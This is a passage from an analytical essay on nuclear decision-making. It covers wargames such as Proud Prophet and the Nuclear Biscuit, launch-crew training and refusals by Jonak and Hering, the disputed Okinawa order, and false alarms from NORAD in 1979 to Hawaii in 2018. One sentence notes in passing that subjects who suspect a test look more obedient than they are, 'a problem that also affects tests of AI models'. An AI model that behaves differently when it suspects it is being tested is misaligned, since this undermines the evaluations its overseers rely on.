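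Ludvik also questioned about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions. In a 1972 game called EPSILON, for example, players said they saw no "real role for nuclear weapons" in a limited conflict and then worried about escalation. Pauly counted this as fear of retaliation, but it could equally count as a judgement that the weapons were not useful. Recoding such cases would change how often each reason for restraint appears, but not which games involved nuclear use. The criticism therefore weakens Pauly's explanation for restraint more than the finding of restraint itself.

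Many scholars believe in a "nuclear taboo", a moral norm so strong that leaders hardly consider using nuclear weapons. Few ethical objections were raised, and Ludvik thinks senior officials would have talked about such a norm if they had held it. That inference seems a little hasty, because people in a strategy meeting may express a moral objection in practical terms. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the political-military games that the RAND Corporation ran in the 1950s, notes that many of RAND's people had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few of them were cavalier about nuclear war, whatever vocabulary they used.

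Pauly's records stop in 1972. A wargame called Proud Prophet, held in 1983, went very differently. Schelling helped design the game, which used real American war plans and involved more than 200 people. The secretary of defence, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff made decisions in secret, by telephone or through the game's director. Weinberger had worried that fear of exposure and embarrassment would distort the players' choices.

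In the game, Soviet forces attacked Western Europe with conventional, chemical and biological weapons. On the fifth simulated day they were near Hamburg, and NATO's northern line was about to collapse. Weinberger authorised eleven nuclear artillery shells, each weaker than a thousand tons of TNT. The Soviet advance paused, but the Soviet team replied with its own nuclear artillery. For a few days both sides fired only near the front. Then they struck air bases and bridges with much larger warheads. Each side used a simulated hotline to explain that its strikes were limited, but neither trusted the other's messages.

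By the seventh day of nuclear fighting, the two teams had destroyed Paris, London, Brussels and every major city in Germany and Poland. The estimated death toll was half a billion, and at least as many people were expected to die later from radiation and starvation. Afterwards, American policymakers lost much of their interest in the idea of controlling a nuclear war.

Proud Prophet was a single game, and its scenario put NATO in a position where the alliance's real plans called for nuclear weapons. Another secretary of defence might have let the front collapse. But the game is an important exception to the pattern of restraint, because the person who ordered nuclear use was the actual secretary of defence, not a stand-in. The escalation also happened in small steps. Weinberger first chose to fire eleven small shells, and each later decision was a response to the one before, so he never had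 to choose between losing Hamburg and killing half a billion people.

The best-controlled wargames are more recent. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams at military colleges, universities and other places in several countries. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented state facing an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour seized a border region after stirring up an uprising there. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

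The researchers randomly varied what each team knew about hacking. Some teams had a "cyber exploit", a way to break into the neighbour's NC3 and cut off its ability to launch. Some learned that the neighbour could do the same to them. Others had both the exploit and the vulnerability, or neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, all of which held the exploit. The rate was 21 per cent among teams that could hack the neighbour and were safe from hacking themselves, and 11 per cent where both sides could hack each other. If the four groups were about the same size, these rates represent roughly six and three teams, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and the contrast with zero in the other two groups is more interesting.

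Most teams whose weapons were vulnerable to hacking became more cautious, and some players doubted that their weapons would work. Schneider and colleagues had expected that fear might drive these teams to strike first, before a hacker could disable their weapons. The exploit was more dangerous than the vulnerability because it made players overconfident. Many planned to disable the neighbour's launch system and then destroy its nuclear forces with conventional weapons, and a few went further. Players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability, although the briefing described both in almost the same uncertain terms. Over 30 per cent of teams without an exploit still included one in their plan for the second scenario.

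Some vulnerable teams also decided to predelegate launch authority or automate retaliation. One ordered lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, even if no nuclear weapon had gone off. A team could therefore make accidental nuclear war much more likely without launching a weapon.

Schneider and colleagues took the low rate of nuclear use as evidence that the taboo is still strong, which is nearly the opposite of Ludvik's conclusion. Their players wrote that they wanted to "avoid nuclear war at all cost" or did not want to cross the line first. These remarks could reflect a moral taboo or a fear of being killed, and the game was not designed to separate the two.

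### Answering a warning within minutes

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, named after the president's code card. A participant puts on a headset, is sworn in as president and soon learns that missiles are on their way. The participant has only minutes to decide how to respond before the incoming missiles destroy America's land-based missiles. Advisers present three options, and the simulation ends when a military aide holds up the codes needed to give the order.

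Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which supported the project. About 90 per cent of 79 participants reportedly chose a nuclear response. In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reposted Guardian article, Kütt similarly said that "only very few decided not to respond".

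In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles puts the share who launch lower, at two-thirds, even when participants hear that the warning might be a false alarm. Among 79 participants, the two figures differ by about 18 people. They may describe different groups, since the project consisted of one experiment and two "controlled observations", and many other people have tried the simulation at demonstrations. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in a research archive, with a release date of December 2025, so other researchers can check the count. Both figures are far higher than the rate of nuclear use in Pauly's or Schneider's games.

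In the summary of a 2024 seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt drew on these results to question whether any president would weigh costs and benefits rationally with a nuclear strike on the way. Weiner told Riles that participants under pressure fell back on familiar military language and tried to protect weapons instead of people.

The main funder was Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. In the group's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, Global Zero's director used the simulation to argue for a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, an end to launch on warning and the removal of land-based missiles. This does not make the results wrong, but the designers chose a situation that shows launch on warning at its worst, with land-based missiles about to be lost and no time to think,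 so they would have learned less about a president who felt free to wait.

### Why the results differ

| Exercise | Who decided | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Dollar | Officials standing in for the president | All-out nuclear attack | No launch before impact and often none at all, as Walrath recalled |
| Pauly's 26 wargames | Groups that included senior officials and officers | Various crises, with nuclear and non-nuclear opponents | Nuclear use reportedly in two games |
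| Proud Prophet | The secretary of defence and other officials | NATO losing a conventional war | Limited first use, then all-out war |
| Schneider and colleagues, second scenario | Teams of four to six, many of them senior professionals | Invasion by a nuclear-armed neighbour | Nuclear use by 9 per cent of teams |
| Nuclear Biscuit | One person, either a student or a policy professional | Warning of an attack, with minutes to respond | Nuclear response by two-thirds to about 90 per cent |

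Part of the difference is that the players faced different decisions. Schneider's teams were in the attacker's position in the two-move game, because nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon against them. Most of Pauly's players seem to have been in that position too, and their most common reason for holding back was fear of retaliation. Their restraint suggests that deterrence was working, rather than that nuclear threats are empty, because these players believed that an opponent might well fire back.

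Silver Dollar and the Nuclear Biscuit both tested the defender's decision but produced opposite results. Walrath may have remembered the refusals best. But the exercises also differed in ways that could have affected the results, including the options they offered.

Weiner later tested this in a survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some people chose only among strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an option labelled "don't launch". More people refused to launch when the list included that option. Those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. They could have refused without the label, but Weiner thinks that in a crisis it didn't occur to them. The article does not give the size of the effect. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write in *Charting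 a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that "many" people choose not to launch when they see the option and that "most" retaliate without it.

Adding a deadlier option can also increase support for a strike. In a survey by Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and others, people considered using a nuclear weapon against Iran to save American troops. Some who had rejected a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians accepted it when they were also offered one that would kill two million. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, and shops use it when they price a medium popcorn to make the large look like a bargain. Post used to advise US Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, so he knows how lists of strike options reach a president.

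The Nuclear Biscuit offered three strikes, and refusing meant rejecting all of them. Schneider's teams picked from a list of sixteen actions, most of them non-nuclear. A team that wanted to look firm could impose sanctions, send special forces or bomb an airfield. This difference probably accounts for some of the gap between 9 per cent and 90 per cent.

Time explains the results less fully. Participants in the Nuclear Biscuit had minutes, while Schneider's players had about three hours for two scenarios and could talk to each other. But players in Proud Prophet had days and still escalated. Extra time helps if people use it to check a warning or find an alternative, but it helps less when an opponent keeps firing and each side has to respond.

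How players made decisions also matters. In most of the wargames a player had to persuade colleagues, and one of Schneider's heads of state reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Biscuit is closer to the real American arrangement, because one person decides. Advisers can also push that person toward launching. If they describe the loss of the land-based missiles as the main danger and mention a deadline, waiting starts to look like a mistake.

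The effect of the players' experience is less clear. Pauly found that senior officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Members of the public can be even more willing to use nuclear weapons. In a 2017 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 56 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on Iran that would kill 100,000 civilians and save 20,000 American troops. When the civilian toll was two million, 48 per cent still approved. Ludvik concluded that researchers should not treat such surveys as a guide to what leaders would do.

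But public opinion can influence officials too. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which British members of parliament and British and American government employees were more willing to support nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons when they learned that the public favoured it. Wargames usually leave the public out, so they may miss one of the pressures on a leader. Weinberger's decision in Proud Prophet also shows that a very senior player can be the first to use nuclear weapons.

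### What a game without consequences can show

People who play these games often find them convincing. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had recently played in wargames designed by Schelling, said the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Richard Burt, a former American arms negotiator, said that people leave the Nuclear Biscuit changed. This realism helps with the parts of a crisis that consist of talking, reading reports and arguing about options, because players do those things in much the same way in a game.

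Nobody dies in an exercise, though, and it is not obvious which way that pushes the results. It may make players bolder. They may also get bored with caution and want to see something happen, having given up a day to play. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks commentary on the science of wargaming, warns that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not.

On the other hand, players risk looking reckless in front of colleagues if they launch, but lose nothing by refusing. The official aboard Walrath's plane could decline to retaliate for an imaginary attack and then go home to an unharmed country. A president whose family had just died would feel grief and anger that no drill can produce. The evidence on emotion and escalation suggests that such feelings would make retaliation more likely, so drills may overstate how often leaders would refuse in a war.

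For these reasons, researchers cannot use a wargame to estimate the probability that a president would launch. Wargames are better for studying what changes people's choices. Schneider's 9 per cent might have been 3 or 30 with other players or a different invasion. But she and her colleagues assigned the cyber exploit at random, so the difference between teams with and without it is harder to attribute to other causes, even with so few launches. Weiner's comparison of two lists of options is informative for the same reason. Pauly's records lack this kind of control, but they include senior officials explaining their decisions to each other, which an experiment with volunteers cannot provide.

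A game also shows only what its rules allow. Schneider's teams wrote a plan for each scenario, but no opponent responded to it. In the second scenario, 81 per cent of the teams put nuclear forces on alert. Among teams playing the version in which both sides could hack each other, 92 per cent attacked the neighbour's nuclear command system. A real neighbour that lost contact with its missiles might have assumed that a nuclear strike was coming. The number of teams that chose to use nuclear weapons therefore understates how close the others came to nuclear war.

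Even if Walrath's memory is exactly right, an attacker could not safely conclude that the American threat was empty. In the two-move game, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter. If each drill had a 1 per cent chance of ending in a launch order, 100 drills would produce no order about 37 per cent of the time, and 300 drills would produce none about 5 per cent of the time. The attacker would therefore need to know of roughly 300 drills without an order before it could be fairly confident that the chance was below 1 per cent. It would also have to assume that a real president would behave like an official on a training flight.

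## Would launch crews obey, and can an exercise they believe is real tell us?

Officers far down the chain of command have to carry out a president's order to launch nuclear weapons, so the threat of retaliation also depends on them. Most of the public evidence about these officers concerns the American crews who control Minuteman missiles, the country's land-based nuclear force.

### How the Air Force trains a crew

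The Air Force recruits missile officers aged 18 to 39 who have a degree and can pass a flight physical. It rejects colour-blind candidates because the consoles use coloured lights. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, a University of Arkansas Press appendix based mainly on a retired chief master sergeant's account, describes two to three months of training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then a month or two at the base where the officer will serve. At Vandenberg, each trainee completes 25 to 30 simulator sessions, ranging from reporting a fault at one silo to launching a whole squadron of missiles. Training at the officer's own base ends with a graded session and a face-to-face briefing to a commander, who certifies that the trainee is fit for duty.

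Everyone who controls nuclear weapons or works directly with them must also stay certified under the Personnel Reliability Program. Stress at home, a death in the family, bad debts or a prescription that causes drowsiness can each take an officer off duty temporarily. Clinics stamp the medical files of crew members and their families so doctors know whom they are treating, and crew members must report worrying signs in themselves and each other. These checks mainly guard against officers who make mistakes or act rashly. A healthy, solvent officer who was privately sure he would never turn his key could probably pass.

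Crews practise handling launch orders repeatedly, and they take tests on the procedure at least once a month. The Air Force wants their actions to be automatic. According to an old saying among crews, if the cook brought a launch message down with lunch, and its codes and format were valid, you acted on it. The training therefore gives officers very little practice at deciding whether to obey.

Evaluators grade crews on accuracy. A former crew member at a North Dakota base recalls in *Minot Air Force Base North Dakota* (2023) that evaluators gave each crew fairly realistic problems in a simulator. Officers who made no major or critical errors were rated "highly qualified", and a numbered pin on the uniform showed how many times they had earned the rating. The scores were not always reliable, even as a measure of accuracy. In 2014 the Air Force found that 34 officers had been cheating on the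 monthly exams, and it eventually decertified 92, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*.

An officer can also be excellent at the launch procedure and unwilling to carry it out. Steve Jonak was two weeks from finishing first in his missile class when the Air Force removed him. Jonak, who later taught maths, told his story in *They did what* (2011), an article in the school newspaper The Kirkwood Call. He said trainees watched classified films about the effects of nuclear weapons in their first days, then signed a statement that "to the best of my knowledge" they would launch on a valid presidential order. At the end of the course they had to sign a similar statement without those words, and he didn't feel able to.

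Jonak called an officer from several pay phones before giving his name, hanging up each time in case someone traced the call. The Air Force sent him to a chaplain, psychiatrists and a lawyer, and discharged him honourably after about eight months. "I enjoyed the training," he said. "I just didn't actually want to do it." This is one man's recollection, and other classes may have worked differently. But if he remembered correctly, the best student in the simulator would not have launched, and the Air Force found out only because he was too honest to sign a document it gave him.

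### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg to become a missile officer. The Watergate scandal was then threatening Richard Nixon's presidency. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane*, Hering went up to his teacher after class and asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He assumed that some system of checks existed and wanted to hear about it, and he never said that he would refuse an order to launch.

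Launch officers had no system they could rely on to check whether the person who gave a launch order was in his right mind. The codes in the order show only that it is genuine.

The Air Force took Hering out of the class. He asked for other duties, but it moved to discharge him instead. It told the board of inquiry hearing his appeal that he had no "need to know" how he could tell whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him in 1975. He became a long-distance lorry driver and later a counsellor. "I thought my actions were proper, but felt shame," he told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who wrote about him in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

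General Russell Dougherty, a senior Air Force commander, gave a less flattering account, saying that Hering had always attached conditions to his promise to turn the keys and would have put his own judgement above the order. Hering insisted that he would have obeyed, though with a troubled conscience. Dougherty's worry is serious, because a crew that stops to wonder about the president's health may fail to retaliate. But Rosenbaum mentions reports that the secretary of defence, James Schlesinger, was so concerned about Nixon that he told officers to check with him before acting on any "unusual orders" from the president. If those reports are right, Schlesinger was quietly adding the kind of safeguard that Hering had asked about.

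The historian Alex Wellerstein helped track Hering down and worked with the journal Hering kept in 1973. In *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, Wellerstein (2017) thinks the case shows what "reliability" means for people who handle nuclear weapons. He trusts the military to find some way around an obviously deranged order, but not around a rash one that arrives in the correct format. In his view, relying on officers to disobey amounts to hoping that the system will fail in a convenient way.

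Removing trainees who admit doubts lowers the share of those left who would refuse a real order. If ten trainees in a hundred would refuse, and half of them admit it and leave, five of the remaining 95 would still refuse, so the rate falls from 10 per cent to about 5. But anyone who has heard what happened to Hering has a good reason to keep quiet, and the more harshly the Air Force treats people who speak up, the less it can infer from the others' silence.

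### The disputed refusal on Okinawa

Much of the best-known story about an American crew refusing an apparently genuine launch order is probably wrong. In that story, the refusal may have prevented a nuclear war.

John Bordne was an Air Force missile mechanic on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American rule. According to Bordne, eight crews there controlled 32 Mace cruise missiles, each with a warhead roughly 70 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. He gave this account to Tovish, who ran an international campaign to abolish nuclear weapons and published it in *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (2015).

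In the early hours of 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a routine radio message to all the crews ended with a coded order to launch. Every part of the code matched. Captain William Bassett, who commanded Bordne's crew, was suspicious because American forces were at DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of readiness, and he understood that a launch order should come only at DEFCON 1. Three of his four targets were also outside Russia. He asked the command post to repeat the message, pretending that it had not come through clearly, and the command post sent the same order again.

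A lieutenant in charge of another crew, whose targets were all in Russia, told his men to go ahead. Bassett ordered two armed airmen to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch without further authority. Bordne then thought it odd that the major reading out the order sounded bored. Bassett rang the major and demanded that he either raise the alert to DEFCON 1 or cancel the launch. The major cancelled it. Bassett, who died in 2011, then told his men never to speak of it.

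The case for believing Bordne rested largely on a second witness. Ota (2015) reported for the Japanese news agency Kyodo, in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, that another veteran had confirmed the story anonymously. Tovish added that Bordne had been truthful about everything Tovish could check. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, also thought Tovish's article deserved publication, because he knew of other launch orders that commanders had sent by mistake.

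Then a reporter for Stars and Stripes, the American military newspaper, found the second witness. According to the newspaper's *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near-launch*, the man said he had been in the power room and missed the whole conversation. He said he had first heard of a launch order from Bordne, no more than a year or so earlier. Six other airmen who had served at the Okinawa sites during the crisis disputed the story. One of them, Gene Stirewalt, said his team, which checked the work of launch crews, would have been deeply involved in any inquiry. Air Force historians found no record of the incident.

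Technical details also count against the story. In the critique *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025), a Mace veteran who co-wrote a history of such missiles, found no evidence that Pacific forces had gone to DEFCON 2. Mace crews were on constant alert whatever the level. Bordne said that Bassett had partly opened one launch door so that the crew could push it up the rest of the way, by hand if necessary, but the doors weighed about 100 tons. In Bordne's account, crews had launch keys and knowledge of their targets, but a former launch officer told Mindling that they had neither. That officer arrived on Okinawa only in 1965, so the procedures might have changed, but Dave Cooper, who was there in 1962, also said that Bordne could not have known the targets.

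The political scientist Scott Sagan warned Stars and Stripes not to read too much into missing records, because militaries sometimes cover up embarrassing events. They do, but Bordne's account has still lost its second witness. Mindling suspects that something unusual did happen on Bordne's shift and that Bordne's memory exaggerated it over half a century. That seems the most likely explanation.

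Even if Bordne's account is entirely accurate, it would reveal little about whether crews are willing to launch. Bassett held back because he thought the order was a mistake, not because he objected to carrying it out. He offered to accept a change to DEFCON 1 as proof that the order was real, and the lieutenant was already convinced without it.

### Exercises that look real

Blair's examples are better evidence that mistaken orders are sent. During the Middle East war of 1967, he wrote, the crew of a nuclear-armed aircraft on a carrier received a real attack order instead of a training one. In the early 1970s Strategic Air Command, which then ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. Blair could vouch for that case because missile crews were briefed on it soon afterwards. Both messages failed a check of their codes or format, so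 no crew had a valid order to obey or refuse.

In the film *WarGames* (1983), the Air Force tests its missile crews with a surprise drill that they believe is real. Two officers in a control centre receive a launch order and authenticate it. The senior one wants to speak to somebody on the phone before he kills millions of people, and he can't bring himself to turn his key. The other officer draws a pistol on him. After the drill, an official complains that he must explain to the president why 22 per cent of the missile commanders failed to launch. An engineer persuades the government to replace the men in the control centres with a computer.

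The 22 per cent figure comes from a line of dialogue, but a similar story circulates as fact. In *ICBM missile crews refusing to launch*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, someone recalled reading about a secret test in the late 1970s in which up to a third of crews refused. Nobody in the discussion could produce a source, and the first person to reply pointed out that the story matched the start of *WarGames*. Given that resemblance and the lack of any document or named witness, the story should not count as evidence.

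When the klaxon sounded, Strategic Air Command's bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, often without knowing whether it was a drill. Starting the engines killed nobody, so a crew could do it with a clear conscience even if the alarm was real. The alerts therefore tested how fast crews responded, but not whether they would drop a bomb.

Army researchers have gone much further in deceiving soldiers. In 1962, Mitchell Berkun and colleagues described putting recruits on an aircraft and staging an emergency to make them think they were about to crash-land in the sea. The men had to fill in forms, including one about what should happen to their belongings if they died. They did worse on the forms than soldiers who filled them in on the ground. In another experiment, a soldier alone at an outpost believed artillery shells were landing around him and that he had to repair his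 radio to get help.

Berkun's team wanted to know how well frightened people perform, and decided that people who know they are safe cannot show this. The same reasoning applies to launch crews. But the recruits had reason to want to succeed at their tasks, because they thought success might help them or their families. A launch officer would be deciding whether to help kill very many strangers, so an experiment on fear is only a partial guide to whether crews would obey.

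### What would a secret test measure?

Suppose the Air Force ran such a test 100 times with different crews, and every crew turned its keys. As with the stand-in presidents' drills, a perfect record would not rule out exceptions. If the true refusal rate is r, the chance of seeing no refusals in 100 independent tests is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when r is 3 per cent. The tests could therefore rule out only refusal rates above about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tests.

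That calculation also assumes that every crew believed the order, which is a much bigger problem. Crews practise constantly and have never received a real order to start a nuclear war. An officer who reads a valid launch message when there is no crisis might reasonably think it is far more likely to be a drill or a mistake than genuine. He then loses nothing by turning the key, while refusing could end his career. Crews who doubt the order can therefore look much more obedient than they are, a problem that also affects tests of AI models.

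If only one crew in ten believed the order, all the doubters complied and 22 per cent of the believers refused, the overall refusal rate would be only 2.2 per cent. A hundred tests would produce about two refusals on average, with roughly a one-in-nine chance of none. With the same proportion of believers, and all the doubters still complying, a refusal rate of almost 30 per cent among believers could go undetected in 100 tests.

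But a test can still be informative when crews doubt that the order is real. If a real order came without warning on another quiet morning, they would probably doubt that one too, and might obey it for the same reason. The test would then be a fairly good guide to what they would do. It would be a worse guide to their behavior in a war that followed weeks of crisis, when officers had been watching the news and worrying about their families. In a sense, constant drilling makes retaliation more dependable by letting crews launch without fully facing what they are doing. That helps deterrence, but it also makes crews more likely to carry out a mistaken order.

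A test could also exaggerate refusal. A careful officer might stop because a launch order made no sense without an international crisis, as Bassett supposedly did when his targets looked wrong. In an actual war he would have no such reason to hesitate. To tell him apart from an officer with moral objections, the testers would have to ask both what they had been thinking, and neither would have much incentive to be frank. People who refused would be tempted to say they had seen through the test, while people who obeyed would be tempted to deny it.

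The result would also apply only to crews selected and trained in the same way. The officers who took part would have been through the screening that removed Jonak and Hering, and through dozens of simulated launches, so their behaviour would not show what ordinary people do when ordered to fire a nuclear weapon. It would not show what Russian or Chinese crews would do either, because their selection and training are different.

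Staging the test safely would be difficult. Crews constantly monitor the status of their missiles, so the testers would have to disable the weapons without the console showing it. One contributor to the Straight Dope discussion, who said he had worked with Air Force nuclear weapons though not missiles, was sure that anything resembling a real launch order would happen only in a simulator, because a mistake with live missiles would be too terrible to risk. But the simulator is at the main base, so crews would know they were in it. To convince them, the testers would have to accept the risk of running the test near real missiles.

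Deceiving launch crews could hurt people even if no missile was launched. In the film one officer points a gun at another, and Bordne's story includes an order to shoot a lieutenant. Two frightened officers who disagreed about whether to launch might well do the same. Those who turned their keys would have to live with knowing that they had been willing to kill millions of people, and that their own commanders had tricked them into finding out. The Air Force could not have asked for their consent without spoiling the test.

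News of the test would also get out. Once crews knew that an order that looked perfectly valid might be a test, the next test would be less informative, and they might obey a real order too easily or make phone calls to check it first. An adversary might also learn the results, and a leaked refusal rate for missile crews could damage deterrence as much as a story about a hesitant president.

### Would refusals stop a launch?

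A 22 per cent refusal rate, which the engineer in *WarGames* treats as a disaster, would hardly matter under the launch rules the Air Force describes today.

Votes from any two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch all its missiles. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, several crews together can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

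Suppose that each crew refuses with a probability of 22 per cent, whatever the others do. The launch fails only if all five refuse or if exactly one agrees:

0.22⁵ + 5 × 0.78 × 0.22⁴ ≈ 0.0097

So the squadron still launches about 99 per cent of the time, and replacing the crews with a computer, as in the film, removes a failure rate of roughly 1 per cent. About 69 per cent of crews would have to refuse for the squadron's failure rate to reach 50 per cent.

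The result depends on the assumptions, as the following table shows. The third row applies the film's figure to individual officers rather than crews, because a crew can vote only if both members turn their keys.

| Assumption | Chance that the squadron launches |
|---|---|
| 22 per cent of crews refuse, all five centres working | 99 per cent |
| A third of crews refuse, as in the rumour | 95 per cent |
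| 22 per cent of individual officers refuse | 92 per cent |
| 22 per cent of crews refuse, two centres destroyed | 88 per cent |
| 22 per cent of crews refuse, three centres destroyed | 61 per cent |
| All five crews make the same choice, with a 22 per cent chance of refusing | 78 per cent |

An enemy attack would therefore make reluctant crews matter more, because fewer centres would be left to outvote them. According to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, an account of a Minuteman control centre that is now a historic site, the second vote could also come from an airborne command post. This gives the Air Force a partial remedy, because a single surviving crew willing to launch would then be enough.

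The sampling problem also looks less serious from this angle. If refusals were independent, a 3 per cent refusal rate, which 100 perfect tests could not rule out, would stop a squadron from launching about four times in a million. Commanders would then have little reason to run secret tests, because they could be quite wrong about individual officers and still be almost certain that the missiles would launch.

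The table's last row is more worrying if you rely on those officers to launch, and more encouraging if you hope they would stop a mad or mistaken order. Crews in the same squadron have the same training, hear the same news and can talk to each other over dedicated lines, so an order that looked wrong to one crew would probably look wrong to the rest. In Bordne's story, one captain held back all eight crews on the island by telephone, including the one that wanted to launch.

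## What have false alarms shown about human judgement?

Before a launch crew receives an order, other officers have to decide whether an attack is happening. Several times they have seen convincing evidence of attacks that did not exist, some of it from tests and drills. None of these false alarms led to a launch, so people often cite them as proof that human judgement prevents accidental nuclear war.

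### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack, as did screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre. According to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of secret memos for President Carter, the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. But the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers outside NORAD noticed the mismatch within a minute because they received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD's computers. Senior officers held an emergency conference and dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

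According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off in response, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether the alert went further. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, but Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had better access to the facts but also a reason to sound reassuring.

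The cause is still uncertain. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many later accounts repeat this. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion and says that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, Congress's auditor, blamed faulty procedures for letting test data into the live computers. But investigators tried for about four months to reproduce the failure and could not. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

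Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning by his military assistant, William Odom, who reported 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dates the calls to the November 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019) places them during a different one, on 3 June 1980. Odom did listen in on the Pentagon's warning conference that night and called it "eerie", which supports the later date. Unlike the stand-in presidents on Walrath's plane, who knew that their attack was imaginary, Brzezinski reportedly believed that he was facing a real one.

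The June alarm also involved a test message. Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, but officers soon realised that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts.

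### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. NATO's officers knew it was an exercise, but historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared it was cover for a real attack.

The exercise that year used new message formats and simulated a move from normal readiness through every stage of alert. The Soviet response was unusual too. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, grounded almost all their other flights for a week and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them. An American general, Leonard Perroots, later reported that one Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

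Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to raise the Western alert in response. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to American intelligence files and conducted more than 75 interviews, concluded that the exercise might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It praised Perroots's decision as "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he had received no guidance about Soviet fears. He may have stayed calm partly because he did not know how worried the Soviets might be. Two CIA officials later warned that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert, with serious consequences (National Security Archive, 2025).

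The historian Simon Miles thinks the danger of war during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise, is largely a myth. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries and found that Soviet allies watched the exercise fairly calmly. Project RYaN, a Soviet effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, was far from ready. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union in 1983, had said two years earlier that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war".

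The two sides rely on different kinds of evidence. American intelligence could observe what Soviet forces did but had to guess what their leaders thought. The archives are better evidence about the leaders, but they are incomplete, and an air force commander may still have been frightened even if the Politburo was calm. Most likely, some Soviet units took serious precautions while their leaders did not expect an attack. If so, Perroots avoided giving nervous commanders a real Western alert to worry about, but he did not prevent an imminent war.

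### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile. According to a federal investigation reported by MPR News (2018), the state's emergency management agency had started an unannounced drill at 8.05 that morning, during a shift change. The drill recording began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the phrase "this is not a drill". One worker said that he had heard only the second phrase, according to the Associated Press (2018), and he sent the public a real warning.

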